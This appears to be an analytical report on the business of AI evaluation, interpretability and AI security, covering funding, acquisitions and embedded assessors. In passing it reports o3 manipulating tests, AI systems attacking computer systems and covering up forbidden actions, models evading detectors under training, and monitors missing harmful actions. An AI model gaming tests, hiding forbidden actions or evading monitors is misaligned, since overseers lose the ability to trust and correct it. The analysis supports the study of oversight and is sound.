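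A developer's invitation to outside testers doesn't guarantee a thorough test. In 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. A developer that gives outside testers only a few weeks can invite them with little risk to its schedule.

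METR had less trouble raising money in 2026 than the hypothesis suggests. In August, it announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, for projects that include risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of monitoring systems. That is nearly as much as Braintrust raised in February, though a commitment may cover several years and METR's backers don't expect to sell a stake. METR is well known, so its success in raising money outside the venture market may not extend to new evaluators.

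In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits while pursuing a stated public purpose. It also set up a product team to work first on monitoring AI agents, according to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety*. One would expect these changes if too few customers would pay for assessments of scheming, because businesses that use agents have their own reason to buy monitoring. But Apollo Research may simply have wanted to put its research to wider use, and it has continued to assess models for OpenAI.

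Investors sometimes fund tests that can produce unwelcome results. Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, raised $40 million in May 2026. According to New Market Pitch, it works with about 15,000 hackers, and its users include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A successful attack just before a launch could delay it, but the attack also gives the developer a specific example to fix or train against. Fewer successful attacks make the model easier to sell to businesses.

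A finding that a model can do dangerous work unaided is less useful in this way, because the ability may be inseparable from what customers pay for. A model that can find and fix faults in a large program for hours at a time can probably also find faults to exploit. The developer may have to restrict the model or wait for better safeguards, and most of the benefit goes to people other than its customers.

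The original hypothesis about venture money is therefore roughly right, although the reason it gives is wrong. Braintrust and Gray Swan both sell tests that can delay releases. Their customers can use bad results to improve their products, and would suffer much of the harm from ignoring them. Four organisations are too few to establish a rule, especially since they also differ in age, legal form and staff.

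### When developers and software companies buy the testers

AI developers and software vendors have bought several evaluation companies, or hired their staff. The table gives what the companies announced for the products.

| Company | Buyer | Year | Plan for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | CoreWeave, a cloud provider | 2025 | Keep selling it, including to users of other clouds |
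| Humanloop | Anthropic, which hired the team | 2025 | Shut it down |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, a database company | 2026 | Keep it open source |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 2026 | Add it to OpenAI's platform for business agents and keep the open-source version |
| Galileo | Cisco | 2026 | Add it to Cisco's Splunk monitoring software |

Humanloop's customers lost the most, because they had used its software to test and adjust their AI products and had to replace it within weeks. Anthropic did not buy the product, but it gained people who knew how to build evaluation tools. Investors may still count the deal as an exit, though it leaves the market with one fewer seller.

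The other purchases suggest that evaluation is useful enough for larger companies to want it in their own products. Weights & Biases sold mainly to people training models, and its evaluation tool was only part of a larger business. The price CoreWeave reportedly paid for it, about $1.7 billion, is therefore a poor guide to what a company that only does evaluation would sell for. The purchase also gave CoreWeave a relationship with many potential customers for its computing, much like the corporate investments described earlier.

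OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates the clearest conflict of interest. Promptfoo tests AI applications for weaknesses, including ones that run on models from OpenAI's competitors. An airline comparing two developers' models might not want one of those developers to own the test. The airline can inspect the open-source version and run it on its own computers, so OpenAI couldn't easily make the test favour its own models without someone noticing. OpenAI could more easily neglect features that help customers test or switch to a competitor's model.

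Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI shows how much customers can care about who owns a supplier. Meta bought nearly half the company at an implied valuation of $29 billion, and Google and OpenAI reportedly moved to cut back their work with it. Scale AI mainly supplied training data, so these competitors worried about revealing their plans to Meta. An evaluation company that tests unreleased models holds similar secrets. Selling it to one developer could drive away the others, so that developer should be willing to pay less for it.

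That problem is smaller for a software vendor such as Cisco, which doesn't compete with the frontier developers. Acquisition by a vendor may therefore be the more natural exit for companies that test ordinary AI products. Investors in companies that test for dangerous abilities have less hope of such an exit, because a vendor's customers have little reason to buy those tests.

### Assessors who work inside the developers

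Outside assessors depend on developers for access, even when someone else pays them. An evaluator with only the public version of a model can't see how the developer monitors it or test a more capable internal version. In early 2026, METR tried assessing AI with broader access. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

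METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one. The developers had to approve any non-public information in the public report. METR designed the exercise to assess the whole company at regular intervals rather than one model before its launch. This makes an unwelcome finding less likely to interfere with a particular release, which may make developers more willing to take part. However, a dangerous model could be in use for months before the next assessment.

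In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI) and Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

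| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Control over conclusions | No veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general veto over publication | OpenAI can request one |

The word "confidential" could cover many kinds of information. If an assessor found that a monitoring system missed 30% of harmful actions, a developer might reasonably withhold details of how to evade the system, but withholding the 30% figure would defeat much of the purpose of the assessment. Readers can judge these arrangements better once assessors have published some critical findings and explained what the developers removed.

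Payment is a separate source of influence. METR has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If it treats the embedded work the same way, donors are paying for it, and Anthropic can't reduce METR's income by ending the arrangement. Apollo Research and Goodfire sell products, so fees from OpenAI, or the hope of a future contract, could matter more to them. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, according to New Market Pitch.

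Evaluators have started to set standards for such conflicts. Transluce helped release one called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict. Such a standard would be most useful if developers accepted it before choosing their assessors, because an evaluator that alone insists on strict terms may lose the work to another.

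Bank examiners also have powers that these assessors lack, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator and has to make the changes it orders. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release, and a developer can end its voluntary agreement with an assessor. The assessors do, however, see models and safeguards before the public learns of them, which is access that venture funding could never have bought. METR also has to protect what it sees. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers got no sensitive information.

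### What researchers publish about AI in everyday use

Much of what companies learn from evaluating AI never becomes public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. It identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025.

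The researchers took most papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, to help identify the safety papers and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise when AI is in use, such as those involving medical advice, finance, misinformation and copyright. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

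The companies' safety research had increasingly focused on model testing and alignment, which mostly concern models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk uses and business problems the researchers searched for. These included persuasion, medical and financial settings, and false answers that could expose a company to lawsuits.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives help explain the gap, because a company may not want to publicise harm from its own product. But only 6% of the universities' papers covered the same subjects, and universities have no chatbot sales to protect. A lack of data is a likelier explanation for the universities' low share, since the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The companies may also have studied these problems without publishing the results.

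The method could also miss some relevant work. A paper about a hospital chatbot might not use any of the chosen words in its title or abstract, and the researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website by hand. The data end before the recent growth of AI agents and embedded assessments. The study is better evidence of what the public could learn by early 2025 than of how much testing companies were doing.

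Software such as Braintrust and LangSmith already collects much of the missing information. Thousands of companies can see when their own AI products fail, but an outsider can't combine their records to learn, for example, how often medical chatbots give dangerous advice. Strauss and colleagues point out that such tools make it increasingly practical to give researchers standardised access to these records. But a company's records of its chatbot's mistakes could help someone sue it, so Strauss and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that share them.

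## Companies that sell interpretability

Two kinds of company sell explanations of AI. Fiddler AI and similar vendors explain and monitor the predictions of ordinary models, such as a bank's model for judging loan applications. Goodfire and Resect AI make tools that inspect or change the internals of large models, including the ones behind chatbots. The two kinds of product need different access to the model and have different customers, so Fiddler AI's sales are weak evidence of demand for what Goodfire and Resect AI make.

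### Explaining ordinary predictions

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 30% chance of defaulting, and the bank turns the applicant down. Explanation software can change one fact about the applicant at a time and record the new prediction. If an average income would lower the risk to 18%, while one fewer missed payment would lower it only to 27%, income mattered more. Software like this needs only the model's inputs and predictions, not its internals. Banks have a use for these explanations because US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

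Fiddler AI changed how it described its business between 2021 and 2026. When it raised $32 million in June 2021, it called itself a market leader in "Machine Learning Explainability". By 2022 its announcements were about managing models' performance. In January 2026 it raised another $30 million and described its business as "observability and security", according to its *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Deliver the First Control Plane* (2026). The control plane in the title is software for supervising a company's AI agents from one place.

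Fiddler AI's revenue grew 400% in 18 months, according to BriefGlance's *Fiddler AI Raises $30M to Build the Control Plane for Enterprise AI* (2026). This is almost a tripling each year, but the percentage could describe growth from $1 million to $5 million or from $10 million to $50 million. The company may have stopped making explanations its main selling point because too few customers would pay for them alone, or because AI agents offered a bigger market.

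### Goodfire's investors and customers

Goodfire, founded in June 2024, has raised three rounds of funding. The details come from *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, and Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised on the second round.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Main product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools to help developers debug models |
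| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform for reading and changing a model's internals |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | A platform for designing and monitoring models and for scientific discovery |

The February round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. Menlo invested in the seed round before leading the next one, and B Capital joined the 2025 round before leading the 2026 one. Both therefore knew the company as investors before they committed more money. Backers who keep investing also reduce financing risk.

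The investors' published reasons mostly concern control over models. Anthropic joined the 2025 round, which Longterm Wiki describes as its first direct investment in another company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability one of the best bets for turning neural networks into "understandable, steerable systems". Work-Bench, a venture firm that invested in the first two rounds, stressed the founder instead. It had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. This fits the surveys in which investors rank founders as the most important factor, and it suggests that a founder without such connections might have had more difficulty raising money for the same idea.

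Goodfire emphasizes safety when it describes its mission, but it sells its work as a way to build better models and make scientific discoveries. It used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). It also identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that the company Prima Mente trained on chemical marks that affect how genes work. A business has reasons to pay for either result even if it has no interest in preventing disasters.

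Training is the most saleable use of interpretability, but this use is disputed and could reduce the technology's value to the public. If training rewards a model whenever a detector finds no sign of a hallucination, the model may learn to be accurate, or it may learn internal patterns that the detector can't recognise. A customer might be satisfied as long as the answers improved, but anyone who later relied on the same detector to find concealed misbehaviour would be worse off.

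Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners, but does not disclose its revenue or what any of them pay. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B at $1.25B valuation to enhance AI interpretability* (2026) also lists Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that worked with Goodfire on detecting personal data in several languages. Investors valued Arena at 31 times its annualised revenue in October 2026. Goodfire would need about $40 million in annual revenue to justify its February valuation at that multiple. Investors may have paid for its researchers and prospects rather than its sales.

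In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

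A fund with a 15% stake would receive $750 million from a $5 billion sale, enough to repay the $500 million fund in the earlier example 1.5 times over. The startup in that example was valued on its revenue, which would be low with only a handful of customers. A developer with an urgent problem might pay far more than revenue justifies, so a large fund could rationally back an interpretability company that never had many customers. But OpenAI only explored a purchase, and a sale to one developer could make that developer's competitors unwilling to show Goodfire their models.

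Investors had put about $207 million into Goodfire before OpenAI's interest became public, which suggests they had not overlooked this market. OpenAI's talks with the company followed costly incidents, as one would expect if weak demand had been the main constraint.

### What Resect AI expects businesses to buy

Resect AI launched in September 2026 with $25 million to reduce hallucinations. SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026) describes its product as an "accountability layer" for businesses' AI. According to Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding*, the money came from private equity investors, so it isn't evidence that venture funds wanted to back a second interpretability company.

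Most monitoring products check a model's answer after the model has written it. According to GeekWire, Resect AI says its technology works inside the model while the model is producing the answer. For example, if a lawyer asks for a court case that supports an argument and the model is about to invent one, Resect AI's software is meant to detect this from the model's internal activity, change that activity and record what happened.

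The record may matter as much to sales as the correction. A company in a regulated industry could show it to auditors, so its compliance department might help pay for the product. Resect AI is betting that businesses will buy accuracy and proof of oversight, with interpretability as the method. At launch, it had not yet released its open-source technology or its business products, so customers had not tested that bet. The products will also have to compete with software that checks finished answers, which works on rented models as well.

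### Why there are so few companies

Four obstacles could explain why Goodfire has so few competitors.

Interpretability tools need access to a model's internals, so businesses that rent their models usually can't use them. Prima Mente could work with Goodfire because Prima Mente had built its own model. Size seems to be less of an obstacle, since Goodfire has collected internal data from a model with a trillion parameters. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's latest methods work on models whose developers haven't published the designs, though at least some of the methods probably do.

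Limited access doesn't explain why so few companies serve the businesses and laboratories that run their own models or adapt public ones. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire also shows that a developer can provide access when it wants help.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Anthropic did that research on its own model as part of its safety tests. A startup would have needed Anthropic's permission to do the same.

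These teams also publish much of what they learn. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary results that its researchers compare to remarks at a lab meeting. Startups can use this free research to build products, but it also helps their customers manage without buying those products.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to explain incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

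Lindsey's update is good evidence that developers increasingly need interpretability, and that Anthropic meets much of its need with its own staff. It is weaker evidence about sales, since a developer with a large team might still buy specialised software.

**Uncertain reliability.** Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year before Lindsey's update. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. The team had earlier reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders are separate models trained to split a network's mixed-up internal activity into distinct concepts.

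Goodfire promoted its researchers' pioneering work on sparse autoencoders when it raised money in 2025. A year later Cammarata, one of its researchers, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the method might be unnecessary. It had seemed essential because single neurons, the small computing units in a network, appeared to do unrelated jobs. One, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases and can study neurons directly. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

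Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The hypothesis interested Altman during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If it is right, tools could become simpler and better. But customers in 2025 would have had good reason to wait, because it was still unclear which method was best.

Even a fairly accurate tool can be hard to use. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful actions but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A security team might switch it off, but a developer investigating a known incident could find it very useful, because they would already know where to look.

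Few companies have an established budget for interpretability or a manager whose job is to buy it. Customers can pay for Goodfire's projects from their budgets for drug research, privacy or model training, and Resect AI hopes to be paid from compliance budgets. Fiddler AI's change of description is consistent with this, since companies already pay to monitor and secure their software.

Goodfire has looked for "a few select design partners" rather than many customers. Custom projects let it learn what buyers need, but each one takes up researchers' time, and a solution for a hospital may be of little use to a bank. The company was at least preparing for more ordinary sales by May 2026, when it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside review of its security controls that large businesses often require of suppliers.

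Few startups sell interpretability tools to frontier developers, probably mainly because startups lack access to the models and the developers do this work in-house. For other customers, reliability and budgets are more plausible obstacles. The two are hard to separate because a manager who can't tell how well a tool works will struggle to justify a budget for it. Neglect by investors seems a weak explanation in Goodfire's case, but Goodfire has famous researchers, and funds might treat a less well-connected team differently.

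### Was the science too immature?

Perhaps no investment thesis could have created this market before the science was ready. The changes of direction at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the dispute over basic methods support that view. If a fund had backed five interpretability startups in 2023, all five might have been building on a technique that researchers later abandoned.

Investors sometimes fund companies whose science is immature. But biotechnology funds can rely on clinical trials, and interpretability has no equivalent that buyers widely accept. The immaturity of the science is a weaker objection to tools that find personal data or reduce false answers, because customers can benefit from them and check the results without a complete theory of the model. The objection is strongest for products that promise to reveal whether a model is concealing something.

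Renewals would be better evidence than initial sales that customers find interpretability useful, because a large company might pay $1 million just to try a fashionable technology. Suppose ten customers each pay $1 million in the first year. If eight stay and each raise their spending to $1.4 million, the company earns $11.2 million from the original group, or 112% of what it earned before. If only three stay at the old price, it earns 30%, and most of the first year's revenue probably came from customers who were only experimenting.

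A renewal would be more convincing if the customer had moved to a new model, because it would suggest that the tool still worked on that model. It would also be more convincing if the customer ran a cheaper monitor on the model's answers, because the customer could then count the problems that only the interpretability tool had caught. A renewal by a hospital or bank with no stake in the seller would be better evidence of demand than a purchase by one of the seller's investors.

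## Companies that secure AI systems

A startup that sells a filter against prompt injection has an advantage over one that sells interpretability tools, because most large businesses already employ someone to buy security products. It also has more potential acquirers. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight acquisitions of AI security startups in 18 months, for more than $2 billion in total. The buyers were established security vendors such as Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

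Existing budgets, ready buyers and AI agents could each explain why AI security tooling grew sooner than the markets for evaluation and interpretability. An agent that can read and change a company's data creates a risk that the company's managers can easily see. Ready buyers seem to have mattered most until autumn 2025, and agents have mattered more since then.

### What security budgets paid for

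Businesses spend heavily on security. Palo Alto Networks alone had revenue of $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025. AI security startups can draw on this spending, as New Market Pitch points out.

But a large security budget may include little for securing AI. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* examined 175 "AI security" startups that raised a Series A, B or C round in 2024 or 2025. Together they raised $8.5 billion, but the 13 that specialised in securing AI systems raised only $414 million, or less than 5%. Much of the rest went to startups that protect networks and staff accounts or use AI to detect ordinary attacks.

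A new product also has to compete with everything else in the budget. If a company spends $10 million a year on security and the budget grows by 5%, it has $500,000 for anything new, and a $200,000 AI filter would take 40% of that. Forrester mentions pressure on security budgets as one reason startups sold themselves early.

Some of these startups probably still had small sales when vendors bought them. F5, which sells software and equipment for running and protecting applications, expected its purchase of the AI security startup CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue. F5's revenue was $780 million a quarter, so CalypsoAI could have had several million dollars in sales without making a noticeable difference, but it can't have been a large business.

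AI security products may sell more easily once a vendor offers them to its existing customers. SentinelOne, a security vendor, bought Prompt Security in 2025. A year later, SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled, and Prompt Security was among the fastest-growing parts of that business, according to Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. Tripling is easier from a small base, but its total revenue grew by only 21%. Security budgets may therefore have helped established vendors more than startups.

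### What the buyers paid

The table shows some of the main purchases, with the dates on which the companies announced them or on which they became public.

| Startup | Buyer | Date | Price | Age at sale | Raised before sale | Price per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | $400 million to $500 million (estimates) | — | — | — |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $634.5 million | About 3 years | — | — |
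| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | $250 million to $300 million (press report) | — | Under $30 million | Over $10 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | About 7 years | Over $40 million | $4 to $4.50 |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $190 million | — | At least $20 million | At most $9.50 |
| AllTrue.ai | Varonis | Early 2026 | $150 million | — | — | — |
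| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed | — | At least $18.4 million | — |

The prices of Protect AI, CalypsoAI and Lakera come from their buyers. The lower estimate for Robust Intelligence is from Security Careers Help, a careers website, and the higher one is from Forrester. AllTrue.ai's price appears in a headline in SecurityWeek's *Check Point Announces Trio of Acquisitions Amid Solid 2025 Earnings Beat*.

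Press estimates of acquisition prices can be far too high. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* put the price of Lakera at $300 million, but Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in cash, net of the cash Lakera held. If the press estimate for Prompt Security was too high by the same proportion, SentinelOne paid a little over $6 for each dollar Prompt Security had raised, not over $10.

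Reported prices for an acquisition can differ partly because they include different things. In its annual report, Palo Alto Networks (2025) put the price of Protect AI at $634.5 million. It also gave Protect AI's staff share awards worth $106.5 million, but counted only $27.1 million of that in the price because the rest was pay for future work. Adding the other $79.4 million brings the total to $713.9 million, close to the $700 million upper limit in press reports before the deal. CRN Asia's *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Protect AI for deeper push into AI-SPM* gives Protect AI's founding year as 2022.

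The price per dollar raised also overstates what investors earned, since founders and staff own part of the company. CalypsoAI, launched in 2018, had raised over $40 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *F5 To Buy CalypsoAI In $180 Million Deal*. If investors had put in exactly $40 million and owned 60% of the company, they would have received $108 million of the $180 million price, or $2.70 for each dollar invested. That is well below the fivefold return that venture firms typically said they wanted in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. Prompt Security's investors probably earned a much higher return.

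Even the largest of these sales would return only a small part of a large fund's money. With a 15% stake in Protect AI, the $500 million fund from the earlier example would have received about $95 million, or 19% of its size. The same stake in CalypsoAI would have returned $27 million, about 5% of the large fund but more than half of a $50 million one. Quick sales to security vendors therefore make AI security attractive mainly to smaller and more specialised funds.

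### Why vendors bought, and whether startups followed

According to Forrester, vendors wanted skilled staff, finished products and early customers, and above all wanted to avoid "being the only major player without an AI security story". A vendor worried about that might buy a startup before many customers had asked for the startup's product. The prices in the table are therefore better evidence that vendors wanted to buy startups than that customers wanted the startups' software.

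Some investors backed these companies before the buying began. Paladin Capital Group first invested in CalypsoAI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and led the company's $13 million Series A. Paladin's founder, Michael Steed, said the firm had expected AI to need new kinds of protection. Steed was announcing a profitable sale, so he had reason to stress the firm's foresight, but the investment date supports his claim. Citi Ventures, the bank's investment arm, backed Lakera in August 2024, the month Cisco's first big purchase became public. Purushotham (2025), the head of Citi Ventures, credited Lakera's private training data and its founder's belief that AI agents would need a security layer in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*.

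These investors hadn't overlooked AI security. They may have been counting on a vendor to buy the companies they funded, but CalypsoAI's backers waited five years for a sale, and in 2020 they couldn't have known which vendors would want the company.

Corporate investors don't always buy the startups they back. F5 took part in Prompt Security's $18 million Series A, but SentinelOne bought the company, and F5 bought CalypsoAI a month later.

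The sales might have encouraged other founders to build similar products. Economic theory predicts that founders will design products for likely acquirers, although the effect Warg measured was small. Vendors announced at least five purchases in August and September 2025. In one, CrowdStrike paid about $260 million for Pangea, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025). New Market Pitch counted 11 funding rounds for AI safety companies in the next three months, up from five or six in each of the previous three quarters. Three of the 11 companies, Portal26, Lumia Security and Ciphero, track how employees use AI, as Pangea did.

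The purchases may have helped these startups raise money but probably didn't inspire their products. A company that raised money in November had almost certainly started building before September. The number of rounds also fell back to five in the next quarter. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the first products of startups founded in 2026 resemble what vendors had just bought more than what customers were asking for.

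### Agents made the risk easier to see

Someone who tricks an airline's chatbot into promising a refund starts a dispute between the airline and a customer, but if they trick an AI agent with access to the payment system, the airline may lose the money immediately. An agent's mistakes also leave records, such as a payment or a deleted file, that a head of security can show to whoever approves the budget.

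Funding shifted towards products for agents in late 2025. Of the 17 companies on New Market Pitch's list that raised money in the first nine months of 2025, three had descriptions that mentioned agents. Of the 16 that raised money in the next six months, eight did. New Market Pitch wrote the descriptions, and startups often adopt fashionable words for products they already sell, so the real change may have been smaller.

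Several of the newer products control what an agent is allowed to do. Keycard, for example, gives an agent access for a single task instead of permanent access to a whole system. Prompt Security's software sits between AI applications and the outside tools and databases they connect to. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* puts the number of known connection points at more than 13,000. Prompt Security's software gives each one a risk score and can allow, block or edit what passes through.

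Later deals followed the same direction. In June 2026, Arcade.dev, which controls which business systems agents may use, raised $60 million, five times its seed round of the year before. The investors included the bank Morgan Stanley and the IT services company Wipro. Check Point reportedly paid about $150 million for three companies, including Cyata, which finds and controls AI agents. One of the other two accounted for $85 million, so Cyata must have sold for less than $65 million.

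Cisco bought Robust Intelligence more than a year before most of this funding, so AI agents can't be the reason the market began. Forrester says Cisco bought the company to check AI models, which is close to evaluation. Some testing companies may therefore have found a buyer sooner by presenting their work as security.

### Alice, Noma and WitnessAI

Alice is one of the largest AI security companies that no vendor has bought. It raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). Under its earlier name, ActiveFence, it spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material, which it now uses to test AI models before release.

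Alice's customers include the model developers Anthropic, Google and Cohere. These developers hire their own testers, but would find it hard to quickly reproduce the material Alice has collected over eight years. Alice also sells to ordinary businesses, which use its software to set their own rules for an AI product and look for data leaks. Because of these customers, Alice depends less on a few developers than a company that tests only for dangerous abilities does.

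Press reports differ on Alice's valuation. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion. Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million, and Globes, another Israeli outlet, reported $800 million. Alice did not give a figure in its announcement.

The reported valuations may differ partly because investors quote a company's value either before a funding round or after it, when the value includes the new money. A company worth $800 million before raising $140 million is worth $940 million afterwards, which is close to $1 billion. The valuation determines what share of the company the investors get. Their $140 million would buy 14% of a company worth $1 billion after the round, but 20% of one worth $700 million.

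At any of these valuations, Alice is worth more than Palo Alto Networks paid for Protect AI. To make a profit, its newest investors will need a stock market listing or a larger sale than any in the table. SentinelOne, a possible buyer, may already own a stake. Bloomberg and the Israeli press reported that it took part in the round, although it competes with Alice for some customers through Prompt Security.

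Noma Security and WitnessAI sell mainly to large businesses rather than model developers. Noma helps these businesses find the AI systems and agents their staff use, check how they are set up, and block harmful actions. It has raised $132 million in total, including $100 million in July 2025, less than a year after its previous round. The July round was almost a quarter of the $414 million Software Strategies Blog counted for the whole field over two years. WitnessAI, which controls what company data may pass to AI tools and agents, has raised more than $85 million in total, including $58 million in January 2026.

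Neither company has published sales figures that would show whether its investors are paying for existing demand or betting on future demand. Both compete with vendors that can add similar features to products customers already have. Forrester expects those products to include AI security and advises customers to ask whether it will cost extra. It also warns that combining the products takes time, which gives independent companies a chance to win customers first.

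### What the spending covers and what it leaves out

Most of these products protect the business that buys them. Two other kinds of protection matter at least as much to the public, but far fewer startups sell them.

| What needs protecting | Typical product | Likely buyer | Who bears the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's data and applications | Filters, and limits on what agents may access | A company's head of security | Mainly the buyer and its customers |
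| Model weights | Strict access controls and secure computers | Model developers | The developer, and the public if a thief misuses the model |
| People affected by a model's own misbehaviour | Tests before release, and monitoring of what the model does | Model developers and companies that run agents | The buyer, or strangers |

New Market Pitch's descriptions of the 33 deals on its list don't mention protecting model weights from theft. A business that rents a model has no weights to protect, so the main customers are the few companies that train models. They have a strong reason of their own to pay for protection, because a thief could take a model that cost billions to create. But they can use their own staff and ordinary security products, so the lack of startups is weak evidence that developers neglect the problem. Developers may still spend too little, since a thief could remove a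 model's safeguards and harm people who have no connection to the developer.

Products that limit an agent's access also give some protection against misbehaviour by the model itself. An agent that is only allowed to read one folder can't delete another, whether an outsider tricked it or it was pursuing its own goal. A filter that looks for hostile instructions is much less useful against this kind of misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves on its own may never have received any.

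Even good access limits mostly enforce the buyer's rules. Suppose a company's agent sends thousands of misleading messages to strangers to complete a sales task. The agent hasn't leaked data or used a system without permission, so a product designed to protect the company might not raise an alarm. The company could add a rule against such messages, but it would have less reason to pay for enforcing that rule than for protecting its own files.

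Alice's pre-release tests come closer to covering the model's own misbehaviour, because they check for actions the developer didn't intend as well as weaknesses an attacker could use. They can't show everything a model will do once thousands of businesses have connected it to their own systems. After release, developers and customers do the monitoring, and each sees only part of what happens.

### When developers sell security too

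Developers build safeguards into their models. Infosecurity (2026) describes OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo as part of a wider effort by AI companies to bring security expertise in-house. The danger for startups is that customers will accept whatever protection comes with the model.

Suppose a business would lose $1 million a year to attacks on its AI system, and a startup's filter would prevent 95% of those losses. The filter is worth up to $950,000 a year to the business. If the system's developer then adds a free filter that prevents 80% of the losses, all of which the startup's filter would also have prevented, the startup's filter is worth only up to $150,000 a year, less than a fifth of its earlier value, even though it works as well as before.

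A developer's free filter hurts startups less when customers also use other developers' models, because the developer has little reason to protect its competitors' models equally well. If half of the losses came from models without a free filter, the startup's product would still be worth $550,000. Prompt Security's software works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as models that a company runs itself.

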